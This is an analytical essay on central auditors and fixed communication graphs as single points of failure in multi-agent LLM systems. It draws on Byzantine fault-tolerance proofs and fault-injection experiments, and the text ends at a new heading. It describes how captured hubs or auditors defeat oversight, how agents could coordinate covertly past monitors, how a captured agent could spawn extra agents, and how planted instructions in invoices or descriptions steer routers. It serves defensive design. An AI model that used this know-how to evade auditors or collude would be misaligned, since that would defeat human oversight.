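# Central auditors and fixed communication graphs as single points of failure in multi-agent AI systems

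## The argument and the terms it uses

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, called agents, that each run on a large language model and work together by exchanging messages. Many such systems rely on one agent to direct or check the others, and their designers decide before the work begins which agents may message which others. Critics regard both the central agent and the fixed communication plan as single points of failure, meaning that the breakdown or takeover of either is enough to make the whole system unsafe. They propose sharing or rotating the checking among agents, and routing messages around agents that an attacker has taken over.

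The worry about single points of failure is older than AI. Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, asked how several hundred communications stations could stay in contact after an enemy attack. He observed that a network with one central station is obviously vulnerable, because destroying the centre cuts off all the end stations from one another. Much of the newer argument depends on a difference between Baran's stations, which either worked or fell silent, and language models, which usually keep producing fluent text when they have gone wrong.

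### Agents, orchestrators and auditors

An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. The model receives an observation and produces a next step, and the software around it carries out that step (a web search, a line of code, a payment) and returns the result to the model. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this software scaffolding. The scaffolding gives each agent its own role, memory and tools.

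An orchestrator is an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. According to *InconLens* (2026), it also tracks progress and decides whether to continue, revise the strategy or stop. *InconLens* lists centralised systems of this type among the most widely used. Reid and colleagues point out that the agents that receive the parts generally have no access to the full task. These agents would therefore have difficulty noticing if the orchestrator split the task badly.

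An auditor is an agent or program that inspects other agents' messages or actions and can flag or block them. Auditing is a separate job from orchestrating, though one component may do both. Each check costs money because it is another call to a model, so *BRA-Audit* (2026) treats choosing which steps to audit as a problem of spending a limited budget. Some designs replace the single auditor with a committee, a group of auditors that decides together and is often drawn at random. A committee's quorum is the number of members that must agree before the system accepts a result. In designs that send the same message along several routes, a quorum is the number of copies that must match. A trusted anchor is any component that the rest of the design assumes to be honest. The auditor or the program that draws the committee may be one.

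### Five communication graphs

The communication graph, or topology, is the map of which agents can send messages to which others. Agents are its nodes and channels are its edges. A static topology is one that the designers fix before a task starts and that doesn't change while the task runs. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works, lists five common shapes: chain, ring, star, tree and complete graph.

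The examples here use seven agents and channels that carry messages both ways. In a chain, six channels connect the agents in a line, and losing any agent except the two at the ends splits the line in two. Joining the ends makes a ring. If a ring loses one agent, the other six still form a chain. In a star, one agent is the hub and has a channel to each of the other six. These outer agents have no channels to each other, so all traffic between them goes through the hub, as Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *Topology Matters*. A tree arranges the agents in layers, for example with one at the top, two below it and two below each of those. Losing the top agent splits this tree into two groups of three. In a complete graph, every pair of agents has its own channel, which takes 21 channels, and if one agent is lost, the other six are still fully connected. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*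 (2026) treats the star and the complete graph as opposite extremes, with the star representing central routing and the complete graph representing open deliberation.

The shape of a communication graph does not determine which agent decides. In the five-agent experiments of *Corrupting Ties* (2026), the fully connected agents decide by majority vote. In the chain, the last agent decides, while in the ring, the last agent sends its output back to the first, which then decides. A chain has no hub, yet an attacker who takes over its last agent controls the answer. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) concludes more generally that nobody can infer safety from the graph alone, based on controlled tasks that separate delivering messages from authorising and executing actions. When every action had to pass a check, the system rejected invalid proofs of permission, but a compromised signer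 could still issue a valid proof for a false claim, and the communication graph would not show how much the system depends on that signer.

### What a failure defeats

A single point of failure is a component whose loss, error or capture is enough to break a stated property of the whole system. Capture means gaining control of the component, whether by breaking into it or by feeding it text that the model follows as an instruction. The property has to be stated because almost any component is a single point of failure for something. For example, if only one agent can query the customer database, losing that agent stops every task that needs the database, even in a complete graph.

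Most of the dispute concerns three properties. Availability means that the work gets done. Integrity means that the result is what honest components would have produced, and it fails when a captured or faulty component corrupts the result. Coverage means that the auditor can inspect the behaviour it is there to check. Coverage can fail even when every component works, because an auditor can vouch only for interactions within its view, as Yang and colleagues put it. Some interactions are outside that view because no channel carries them to the auditor, and others because the budget was too small to include them.

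Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that agents can coordinate through messages that even an observer with access to all of them cannot distinguish from harmless ones. If they are right, neither the central design nor its rivals can guarantee full coverage, and adding or moving auditors would not change that.

### Kinds of fault

The simplest fault is a crash. The component stops, and its silence gives it away.

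Gray failure, in which a component keeps answering but its work gets worse, is harder to deal with. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud and defines the term as a case where at least one user of a system finds it unhealthy while the system's own observer finds it healthy. In the paper's example, a network sends traffic along another path when a switch crashes, but typically keeps using a switch that silently drops some of its packets, since the routing protocol has no information about the fault. The proposal to reroute messages has the same limit, as spare paths help only once something has detected the fault. *MeshHeal* (2026) applies the concept to language-model agents and uses the reviewed quality of an agent's output as the sign of failure, because a reply alone is little evidence that the agent is healthy.

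A Byzantine agent may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different neighbours. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 2019, reprinted from 1982), in which generals must agree on a battle plan by messenger while traitors among them try to confuse the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) counts agents that refuse to respond, score rivals' answers at zero or collude. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) also counts an agent that follows the rules but gets the answer wrong, reasoning that other agents cannot tell error from malice. A result about "Byzantine agents" may therefore concern saboteurs or merely weak models.

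Some faults spread through messages. Reid and colleagues give an invented example from a manufacturer, in which a forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and takes 10,500 units for 105,000. The purchasing agent accepts the figure and places rush orders for the larger quantity, and the planning agent then receives the inflated forecast too. No attacker is involved, and every channel works as designed. When a message turns its receivers into new sources of the fault, the spread resembles an infection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the number of bad agents is fixed and known in the standard Byzantine model, whereas an infection changes that number during the run.

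### Central and static are separate complaints

A system can have a central auditor without a fixed communication graph, or the reverse, though critics often object to both together. Baran had already distinguished the two problems. In one simulation, he gave every pair of stations three separate paths, chosen in advance. The network had no centre, but communication fell markedly when stations or links were even slightly unreliable. In another, stations could find any surviving path, and a network with about three times the minimum number of links withstood very heavy attacks with little further loss. The simulations used different measures of survival, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Choosing a path after the damage helps because the switch has more paths to choose from.

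The opposite case, a changing graph with a centre, is common among language-model agents. *Linguistic Firewall* (2026) describes systems in which agents publish descriptions of their abilities and a privileged router reads these to choose agents for each query. The connections may change with each query, but they all depend on the router, and an attacker can steer the router towards malicious agents by planting instructions in an agent's description. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) reports a related design, CORL, whose orchestrator learns through reinforcement learning how to govern the other agents' interactions as they happen.

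Systems without a centre can also have either fixed or changing communication paths. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) covers both kinds, in systems where each agent decides for itself how to split its part of the task and which agents to pass the pieces to.

| | Graph fixed before the task | Graph changes during the task |
|---|---|---|
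| One central component | A star with a permanent hub, as in *Corrupting Ties* | A router that picks agents for each query, as in *Linguistic Firewall* |
| No central component | A complete graph whose agents vote; delegation along set paths | Delegation in which each agent picks the next one as the work proceeds |

An experiment that compares a fixed star graph with a changing graph that has no hub cannot show whether a difference in results comes from the hub or from the fixed connections. Removing the hub may also remove a defence, because many existing protections rely on a trusted controller, which systems with hop-by-hop delegation lack.

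### A hub and six outer agents

Suppose a company uses seven agents, arranged in a star, to pay its suppliers. The hub is the orchestrator. Each of the six outer agents has one job: reading invoices, looking up purchase orders, keeping supplier records, converting currencies, sending payments or maintaining the ledger. The outer agents form 15 pairs, and every message between two of them goes through the hub.

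If the currency agent crashes, the other five can still reach one another and only foreign invoices are delayed. If the invoice reader crashes, nothing enters the system and all payments stop, even though the graph is no more damaged than in the first case. If the hub crashes, all six agents still work, but none of the 15 pairs can communicate. The system loses availability, but it sends no false payments.

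If a separate auditor at the hub must approve each message, the effect of its crashing depends on how the designers set up the system. If messages wait for approval, the work stops. If messages go through when no verdict arrives, the work continues unchecked, so the company keeps availability but loses coverage. The second outcome is easier to overlook because payments still go out on time.

The harm a captured agent can do depends on its tools as well as its position in the graph. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an invoice and so gains control of the invoice reader, which then reports a false bank account. The reader's only channel is to the hub, so the false number reaches the payment agent only if the hub passes it on. An honest hub can stop it by comparing it with the supplier's record. Capturing the payment agent is more dangerous, even though it has the same position in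 the graph, because it can send money without approval.

A captured hub can alter any message between two outer agents, so integrity fails for the whole system. It can show the payment agent one account number and the ledger agent another, and the two have no channel for comparing them. In a complete graph, the outer agents would have 15 direct channels, one for each pair, and could discover the contradiction if they were designed to look for it.

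The damage a captured auditor can do depends on its powers. If it can only approve or block, it can halt the work by blocking everything, and it can approve whatever another bad component sends, but it cannot forge a payment by itself. It is therefore a single point of failure for availability and coverage, while integrity fails only if another component is also bad. An auditor that can rewrite messages, or that is also the orchestrator, has all the power of the captured hub.

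The auditor's position at the hub makes it both dangerous and useful. From there it can inspect the traffic of all 15 pairs, while an auditor attached to one outer agent can inspect only that agent's traffic. The hub auditor still misses the payment agent's calls to the bank unless the designers route those through it too.

### Three claims

The critics' case comes down to three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

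1. A central auditor is a single point of failure.
2. A fixed communication graph is brittle.
3. The proposed alternatives do better.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MAS-Shield*, make the first of these claims about defences that use a single auditor. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, say that central coordinators simplify control but create a single point of failure, and Jo makes a similar claim about systems that follow a leader. The hub example suggests that the claim is nearly true by definition for some properties and depends on the design for others. It does not settle whether a central auditor is worth having, because a system with one fallible auditor may still be safer than a system with none. Yang and colleagues observe that central control may improve visibility while increasing the impact of its own failure.

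*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the second claim, calling earlier defences "static and passive" because they cannot adapt to an agent that becomes compromised mid-task. Its system keeps a trust score for every agent, disconnects any agent whose score falls too low and connects a fresh copy in its place. A fair test of the claim would put the same fault into the same graph twice, once with such repairs and once without.

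Experiments on these claims often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Some studies count messages and others count agents or whole runs, so rates from different studies are comparable only if their definitions match.

The third claim is a comparison, so it must also account for what the alternatives rely on. Jo removes the leader but assumes an honest majority both among the agents that write answers and among those that score them. Li and colleagues let the graph change but rely on a fast auditor to pass clearly harmless instructions and on a jury of agents with high trust scores to vote on the rest. Adding more agents does not by itself ensure an honest majority. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs, in which case a single well-chosen message could mislead seven auditors as easily as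 one.

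## What proofs say about connectivity, faulty members and trusted nodes

Computer scientists can prove how many faulty members a group with a given communication graph can withstand. The main proofs date from the early 1980s, and later ones mostly concern sensor networks and robots, but they all apply to any group that meets their assumptions. They matter to the dispute over central auditors because a star graph, where all communication passes through one hub, is among the weakest graphs if the hub can become faulty and among the strongest if it can't.

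### Cut vertices and connectivity

A cut vertex is a node whose removal splits a connected graph into parts that can no longer reach one another. In a star of seven agents, only the hub is a cut vertex. Rings and complete graphs have no cut vertices.

Vertex connectivity is the smallest number of nodes whose removal splits the graph. It is one for the star and two for the ring, where removing any two agents that are not neighbours splits it in two. Removing agents never splits a complete graph, so its connectivity is by convention one less than the number of nodes, or six for seven agents. Course notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics define a graph as k-node connected if it stays connected after the deletion of any k − 1 nodes.

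Connectivity measures only the worst case. The star scores one even though six of its seven possible single crashes leave the remaining agents connected.

By Menger's theorem, if a graph has connectivity k, every two nodes have at least k paths between them that share no intermediate node. The ring has two, one in each direction. One surviving path is enough if agents can only crash, but if they can lie, the receiver also has to work out which path carried the correct message.

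### Why one liar defeats a group of three

Lamport and colleagues reduced the problem of agreement to a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent. The messages are unsigned, so a traitor can claim to have received any order.

Three generals cannot meet both conditions if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose a loyal commander orders an attack, but the second lieutenant, a traitor, tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must attack, because the commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second lieutenant truthfully reports his order, so the first receives the same messages as before and must attack again. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must retreat,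 so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

Because three generals cannot withstand one traitor, six cannot withstand two. If six generals had a method that could withstand two traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the method would let three generals withstand one traitor, which is impossible. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f Byzantine ones. Lamport and colleagues proved that the same limit holds for approximate agreement, where the generals only need to attack within ten minutes of one another.

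Four generals can withstand one traitor. The commander sends the order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what it received to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three values it then holds. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still holds two true values and only one false one. If the commander sends three different orders, each lieutenant ends up with the same three values and so makes the same choice.

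Seven generals can withstand two traitors by repeating the exchange, but spreading a single order then takes 6 messages in the first round, 30 in the second and 120 in the third. The generals could combine some of these messages. Among software agents, ordinary code could do the relaying, so the extra messages need not require extra model calls.

The same arithmetic applies to auditors. Suppose a company replaces its single auditor with a group that must reach agreement even if one member is captured. If the auditors' messages are unsigned, the group needs at least four members, whether the company appoints them or draws them at random.

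### Why spare paths must outnumber the liars

The four generals could all message one another directly. In *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, Dolev (1981) proved that when some channels are missing, a group with f Byzantine members can reach agreement only if it has more than 3f members and its communication graph has a connectivity of at least 2f + 1. *The Byzantine generals strike again* (Dolev, 1982) presents these two conditions as sufficient as well as necessary.

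The argument for the connectivity limit starts with four nodes in a ring. Two of them, U and W, separate the other two, X and Y. If U is faulty, it can misreport to each side what the other side sent, while W reports truthfully. X then receives conflicting reports and cannot tell whether U or W is lying, even if it knows that one of them is. In a larger graph with a connectivity of 2f or less, at most 2f nodes separate one part from another. Dividing those nodes into two groups of at most f creates the same problem, since either group could be lying.

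With a connectivity of 2f + 1, the sender can send copies of its message along 2f + 1 paths that share no intermediate member. The f faulty members can corrupt at most f copies, so at least f + 1 correct ones arrive. The receiver accepts a value once f + 1 such paths have delivered it. To stop a faulty relay from inventing extra paths, each member records on the message which neighbour handed it over. All the false copies a relay sends therefore carry its name and count as one path.

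Suppose a company pays its suppliers through a ring of agents, and the invoice reader sends an account number to the payment agent in both directions around the ring. If the two copies differ, the payment agent can detect the error but can't determine which number is correct. It can refuse to pay, which protects integrity but reduces availability.

| Seven agents arranged as | Connectivity | Crashes survived in the worst case | Byzantine members tolerated, unsigned messages |
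|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring with four well-placed extra channels | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Complete graph | 6 | Any number | 2 |

In the complete graph on seven agents, both limits allow at most two Byzantine members, since three would require ten members and a connectivity of seven. Tolerating two requires a connectivity of five, which the graph still has after losing three of its 21 channels, provided no two of them share an agent. Tolerating one takes only 11 channels, compared with seven in the ring.

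These results partly undercut the complaint about fixed communication plans. Dolev studied networks in which every receiver knows the routes in advance and networks in which no member knows even the graph's shape, and found the same limits for both. Fixing the routes beforehand therefore does not reduce the number of liars a group can withstand, as long as the group uses enough independent routes. Baran's simulation of preselected paths did badly because it ignored the graph's other paths. Dolev's proof does not cover graphs that change during the run or systems that identify and remove bad members.

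### What signatures change

Without signatures, three generals cannot withstand one traitor, because a lieutenant can lie about what the commander ordered. Lamport and colleagues showed that signatures remove this difficulty if nobody can forge a loyal general's signature and everybody can check it. The lieutenants can then show each other the orders they received, which exposes a commander who signed two different ones. Three generals can therefore withstand one traitor, and the traitors no longer have to make up less than one third of the generals.

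Signatures also make the requirement on the graph much weaker, since the loyal members only need to form a connected graph among themselves, however many traitors there are. A ring of seven can then withstand any one traitor, because the other six still form a chain, but two traitors that are not neighbours separate the loyal members into two groups. On the star, any number of outer agents may be traitors. If the hub is a traitor, signatures stop it from altering messages between loyal agents, but it can still refuse to pass them on.

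Signatures guarantee that processors agree, but not that what they agree on is true. Lamport and colleagues note that when an input device is faulty, such as a radar that supplies meaningless readings, a solution can at best make all the processors use the same meaningless reading. This matters for agents because an attacker can often capture one without stealing its signing key. If an attacker captured an agent that reads invoices, the software around it would sign its false account number as usual. The valid signature would show who sent the message, but not whether the sender was behaving properly. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2023) makes the same general point about robots and vehicles, stating that "authentication does not equal trustworthiness".

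### Discarding extreme values

Sending copies along many paths requires each member to keep track of messages that have travelled across the whole network. Engineers working on sensor networks and robots wanted a less demanding method, in which each node exchanges messages only with its neighbours. In one common method, repeated averaging, each node holds a number, such as a temperature reading, and keeps replacing it with an average of that number and its neighbours' numbers until they all converge. One bad node can defeat this method by never changing its number, which gradually pulls all the others towards it.

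In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) studied a filtering rule that prevents this. The rule assumes that each node has at most F bad neighbours. Before averaging, each node discards the F highest values above its own and the F lowest values below its own. If fewer than F values lie on one side, it discards all of those.

Suppose a node with a value of 50 has neighbours that report 10, 48, 52, 55 and 900. A plain average of all six numbers is about 186. With F set to one, the node discards 10 and 900 and averages the rest, which gives 51.25.

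The rule keeps honest nodes within the range of their starting values. If a node keeps a bad value higher than its own, it must have discarded F other values at least as high. Together, these values come from F + 1 neighbours, so at least one of those neighbours is honest. The bad value is therefore no higher than some honest value, and the same argument works for low values.

Staying within the range does not ensure that the nodes agree, and connectivity is the wrong measure of whether they will. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight nodes in two groups of four. Each node has channels to every other node in its group and to two nodes in the other group. This graph has a connectivity of five, so by Dolev's limits it can withstand two Byzantine members. But if one group starts at 10, the other starts at 20, and F is two, every node discards the two values from the other group as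 extreme. No node ever changes its value, so the two groups never agree, even though none of the nodes is faulty.

*Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (Zhang and Sundaram, 2011) introduced the measure that does work, r-robustness. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside that group. Such a node receives enough outside opinions that the filter cannot discard them all, so its own opinion shifts and starts to shift the rest of its group.

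LeBlanc and colleagues' exact condition for Byzantine nodes is that the graph must be (F + 1)-robust after the bad nodes are removed. The complete graph on seven nodes again tolerates two bad nodes, because the five honest nodes form a complete graph, which is 3-robust. The ring again tolerates none. Removing one node leaves a chain, which is not 2-robust because, when it is cut in half, no node in either half has more than one neighbour in the other.

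If faulty nodes must broadcast, sending the same value to all their neighbours, a complete graph of seven nodes can withstand three of them instead of two. A shared message board that every agent reads would impose that restriction, but every agent would then have to trust whoever runs the board.

LeBlanc and colleagues also proved that honest nodes in a changing graph still reach agreement if the graph is sufficiently robust at regular intervals, even if it is weak in between. In a simulation with 14 nodes, they removed about half of the channels in nine out of every ten steps, which slowed agreement but did not prevent it. A changing graph must still have enough channels at some point.

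Even with the filter, a bad node can steer the outcome to any point within the honest range by holding its own value there, as LeBlanc and colleagues note about their simulation. If honest estimates of a payment run from $1,000 to $5,000, an attacker might be able to settle it at $5,000. The filter also needs values that can be ranked. It could apply to the scores that agents give an answer, but not to a paragraph of text, which has no highest or lowest value. Self-Anchored Consensus and CP-WBFT are two attempts to bring fault-tolerant agreement to language-model agents.

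### Nodes that nobody can compromise

The results so far allow any member to be faulty. *Resilient Consensus Protocol in the Presence of Trusted Nodes* (Abbas, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2014) examines what changes if some nodes are so well secured that no attacker can compromise them. It keeps the setting of repeated averaging but changes the filter. A node with trusted neighbours ignores every value outside the range spanned by its own value and theirs.

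Their main theorem is that if the trusted nodes form a connected dominating set, all the honest nodes reach agreement no matter how many of the other nodes are bad. A set of nodes is dominating if every node outside it has a neighbour in it, and connected if its members can reach one another without leaving the set.

The proof has two steps. First, trusted nodes ignore anything outside the range of trusted values, so adversaries cannot push them apart. Because the trusted nodes are connected, their values converge. Second, every other honest node has a trusted neighbour, which then pulls it towards the common value.

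Abbas and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary if the number of adversaries has no limit. A node without a trusted neighbour might have only adversaries around it, and they could hold it at its starting value forever. If the trusted nodes form two separate clusters, the clusters could settle on different values.

The hub of a star is a connected dominating set by itself, and so is any single node in a complete graph. The tree of seven needs three trusted nodes, the top one and the two below it. A ring of seven needs five, because a connected set on a ring is an unbroken arc, which covers only its own members and one more node at each end. That leaves two nodes that could be adversaries, so "any number of adversaries" means at most two here.

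The theorem can therefore justify a central auditor. If a company can afford to secure only one component properly, the star lets that component protect all the others, while the ring would require the company to secure five. The same star had the worst score in the table of Byzantine tolerance, and the results differ only because the theorem assumes that the hub cannot go bad.

When the rule of Abbas and colleagues is applied to a star whose only trusted node is the hub, the hub has no trusted neighbours, so it ignores every value that differs from its own. Its value never changes, and all the honest outer nodes converge on it, which the theorem counts as consensus. *Resilient Dynamic Average Consensus based on Trusted agents* (Bhattacharyya and Kalaimani, 2023) proves a similar theorem for quantities that change over time. There too, the honest agents track the average of the trusted agents'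 measurements alone, to within a bounded error. If a trusted node is uncompromised but mistaken, its mistake will therefore carry over to the others.

*Leveraging Diversity for Achieving Resilient Consensus in Sparse Networks* (Ghawash and Abbas, 2019) calls it "highly optimistic" to assume that trusted nodes will always work properly. The assumption is even harder to defend when the trusted node is a language model. Trusted nodes in these theorems receive numbers, which cannot take control of them, but an auditor built on a language model reads text written by the agents it checks, and that text may contain instructions. A simple program that only compares an account number with a supplier's record is closer to what the theorems require, though it can check much less.

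Securing slightly too few nodes may not increase the number of bad nodes a network can withstand. Abbas and colleagues describe a network of 14 nodes that can withstand one bad node without any trusted ones. Its smallest connected dominating set has four nodes, and no choice of three trusted nodes enables it to withstand two bad ones. In another network, two trusted nodes were enough to withstand one attack, although the smallest connected dominating set had three. *Improving Network Connectivity and Robustness Using Trusted Nodes* (Abbas, Laszka and Koutsoukos, 2018) develops the idea into a general way of strengthening a network without adding channels. Choosing the right nodes can be hard in large networks. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust in Resilient Distributed State Estimation* (Mitra, Ghawash and colleagues, 2020) proves that the choice is NP-complete for a related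 problem, in which sensors jointly estimate the state of a system. This means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

Mitra and colleagues also compare trust with two other ways of protecting a node. A node that needs information from others is safe if it has one trusted source, or if it has 2f + 1 sources of which at most f are bad. It is also safe if it has three sources of different types and an attacker can compromise only one type, because at most one of the three sources is then bad, even if the attacker has captured every node of that type. In one of Ghawash and Abbas's examples, a network reached a given level of robustness either with six additional channels or with three types of node and no additional channels. For this to work, the types must not share a weakness.

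### Trusted players in a human experiment

Hajaj, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks*, tested whether trusted members help when people, rather than algorithms, have to agree. Their 556 participants played 1,080 games. In each game, 20 players had 60 seconds to settle on the same colour, red or green, while seeing only their neighbours' choices. Up to five hidden adversaries earned a bonus if the 20 failed. In some games, one, two or five of the 20 were marked so that their neighbours knew they were not adversaries. Players could also message their neighbours in some games.

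The marked players made almost no difference overall, except in games with messaging and five adversaries, where groups with at least two marked players reached agreement significantly more often than groups with none. Messaging helped much more, raising the rate of agreement by 23.5% with no adversaries and by 54.5% with five.

The experiment did not meet the theorem's conditions, so its result does not contradict the theorem. Hajaj and colleagues placed the marked players at random, so those players did not necessarily form a connected dominating set. Ordinary players were also free to ignore the marked ones, and many apparently did. In a statistical model the researchers fitted to the players' choices, ordinary players tended to give marked neighbours less weight than unmarked ones when choosing their first colour.

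A simulation based on the fitted model suggests that the requirement for trusted nodes to be connected matters in practice. Hajaj and colleagues placed marked players where they would reach as many different neighbours as possible. With five marked players and no adversaries, this lowered the rate of agreement. They guess that some of the five had no channel to one another, settled on different colours and spread the disagreement widely.

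Telling agents which other agents to trust may therefore be much less effective than a rule that makes them act on that information. Language-model agents may behave differently from the people in the experiment. But designers can enforce the rule in the software around each model instead of relying on the model to follow it, an option Hajaj and colleagues did not have with their players.

### Assumptions that language-model agents strain

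The proofs hold for any f bad members, whether or not their faults are independent. Independence matters when a designer assumes that f will be small. Suppose each of seven agents fails on 5% of tasks. If the failures are independent, three or more agents fail together on only about 0.4% of tasks, so a design that tolerates two failures looks very safe. If all seven run on the same model and fail on the same inputs, they all fail together on 5% of tasks, about 13 times as often. The proof is still valid, but it offers no protection because every failure involves all seven agents. In the terms of Mitra and colleagues, seven copies of one model are seven nodes of a single type.

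Dolev also assumes that membership is fixed, that every member knows who belongs to the network, and that the number of faulty members has a known upper limit. But many agent systems let agents start new agents during a task. If one captured agent among seven starts three more under its control, four of the ten members are now faulty. The original group could tolerate two faulty members, and a group of ten can tolerate only three. The limits remain meaningful only if something outside the agents' control decides who may join and who counts as a separate voter, and whatever decides this must itself be trusted.

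The assumption that honest members do not make mistakes is probably the hardest to satisfy. In the proof of Lamport and colleagues, a loyal general always carries out the procedure correctly, and majority voting works because all healthy processors produce the same output from the same input. But two honest copies of a language model can give different answers to the same question. An agent that merely gets the answer wrong then counts toward the limit on Byzantine members, as it does in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. If each of seven agents is independently wrong on one task in five, three or more are wrong on about 15% of tasks, even without an attacker.

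In Dolev's proof, reliable relays forward messages unchanged, and receivers count identical copies. An agent that summarises a message before forwarding it therefore counts as a faulty relay. Two honest summaries of the same message may also differ, so the receiver could reject a true message for lack of identical copies. Designers can avoid this by having ordinary software forward the original text and by restricting votes to fixed options, such as approve or block. Both measures bring a system closer to the conditions of the proofs, but neither ensures that an honest agent's judgement is correct.

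## Experiments that inject faults into fixed communication graphs

Language-model agents do not fit the assumptions of the proofs well, and a well-argued lie can change their answers, so researchers have also tested them directly. In a fault-injection experiment, researchers deliberately introduce a fault and compare the result with a run without one.

These experiments keep the communication graph the same throughout each run, so they show how much designers can achieve by choosing a good graph in advance. This is relevant to the claim that fixed graphs are brittle. Extra channels protected some systems but helped falsehoods spread in others. Much of this difference comes from the types of faults injected, which ranged from lost messages to an agent that argued for wrong answers.

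### Lost messages and random answers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied communication faults that involve no attacker, such as messages that arrive late, incomplete or not at all. They gave three small systems of agents 100 tasks, which included finding information on test websites, repairing real software and doing office work.

In the "sequential" system, a planner instructs a worker, the worker hands its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. The "flat" system adds one channel that carries the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent. In the "hierarchical" system, one supervisor instructs the worker, checks its evidence and makes the final decision. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B.

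The researchers match each run that has a fault with one that has none, and ignore the pair if the fault-free run failed, because a fault could not have made that result worse. They measure loss as the share of the remaining faulty runs that fail. For example, if 60 of 100 tasks succeed without a fault and 45 of those 60 fail with one, the loss is 75%.

The loss was 96.5% to 97.2% in the sequential and hierarchical systems and 36.8% to 61.6% in the flat one, depending on the model. In a matched set of 1,408 cases, switching to the flat graph rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed runs, while switching to another model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%. This makes sense, since a better model still cannot use evidence that never reaches it.

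The flat graph's advantage depended on where the fault occurred. When the worker's evidence failed to reach the verifier, the extra channel raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points, because the deciding agent still received the evidence directly. When a message was lost before the worker had produced its evidence, the advantage was less than one point. Five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment affected the handoff of evidence, so the overall figures mostly measure the value of one well-placed channel.

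The extra channel helped less when the evidence arrived corrupted, raising the success rate by about 42 points. This fits the proofs, in which tolerating lies requires more spare paths than tolerating crashes.

The extra channel also did little to reduce silent failures, in which a run continues without any immediate sign of trouble and then fails. In a matched set of runs, 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat runs failed silently. Most of the silent failures in the flat system came from messages that had lost or changed some content but still looked normal. These failures closely resemble gray failures, and spare paths do not reveal them.

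A smaller test, with 18 runs per condition, shows the limits of spare paths more directly. The flat system succeeded in all 18 runs when corruption affected only the original handoff, but in none when it affected every path. The sequential system failed in all 18 runs even when corruption affected only the handoff, but succeeded in all 18 once the researchers added checks that rejected bad evidence and fetched it again. So a fixed chain could also recover, provided the second delivery was clean.

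In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) made agents fail at random instead of interfering with their messages. Each agent first answers a question alone, then revises its answer in two further rounds after reading its neighbours' answers. Finally, all the agents vote. In every round, each agent independently has a probability p of giving a random answer.

They define the resilience of a system as its average accuracy over all failure rates, divided by its accuracy without failures:

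R = (1 / F(0)) × ∫ F(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

F(p) is the accuracy at failure rate p, measured at six values of p from 0 to 1. If accuracy fell in a straight line from 80% to zero, resilience would be 0.5. In tests of 30 random graphs on a chess task, resilience generally rose with both the number of agents and the number of channels.

More agents and channels also cost more, so Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained a language model to design resilient graphs within a fixed budget. Testing one graph of ten agents on mathematics problems can take hours, which is too slow for training the language model, so they first trained a small neural network to predict the outcome. It learned from 7,936 examples, each recording whether the agents in a random graph had solved a given problem at several failure rates. Its predictions were 86% accurate on examples held back from training.

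The designer was Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. The researchers first trained it on random graphs to write graphs in a valid format with the requested number of agents and channels. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model proposed graphs, the neural network estimated their resilience, and training made high-scoring designs more likely. Invalid or over-budget designs received penalties. Once the graph was chosen, a stronger model rewrote each agent's instructions, using cases in which neighbours had corrected or misled the agent.

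The finished systems were more resilient than those of four competing methods in every setting tested. On hard mathematics problems, they scored about 0.81 with ten agents and 0.85 with 20. The highest possible score is 0.9 if random answers are never correct and failures never improve accuracy, so there was little left to gain. Extra channels no longer helped much, as ten agents scored 0.813 with 10 channels and 0.806 with 30. Rewriting the instructions and designing the graph both contributed to the gains, since resilience fell when the researchers left out either step.

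A good fixed graph therefore seems to be enough for this kind of fault, but the fault is mild. Random wrong answers to a mathematics problem rarely agree, so the correct answer can still be the most common even when four out of five agents fail. An agent that fails in one round may also work normally in the next, and it never tries to convince its neighbours.

### One persuasive liar

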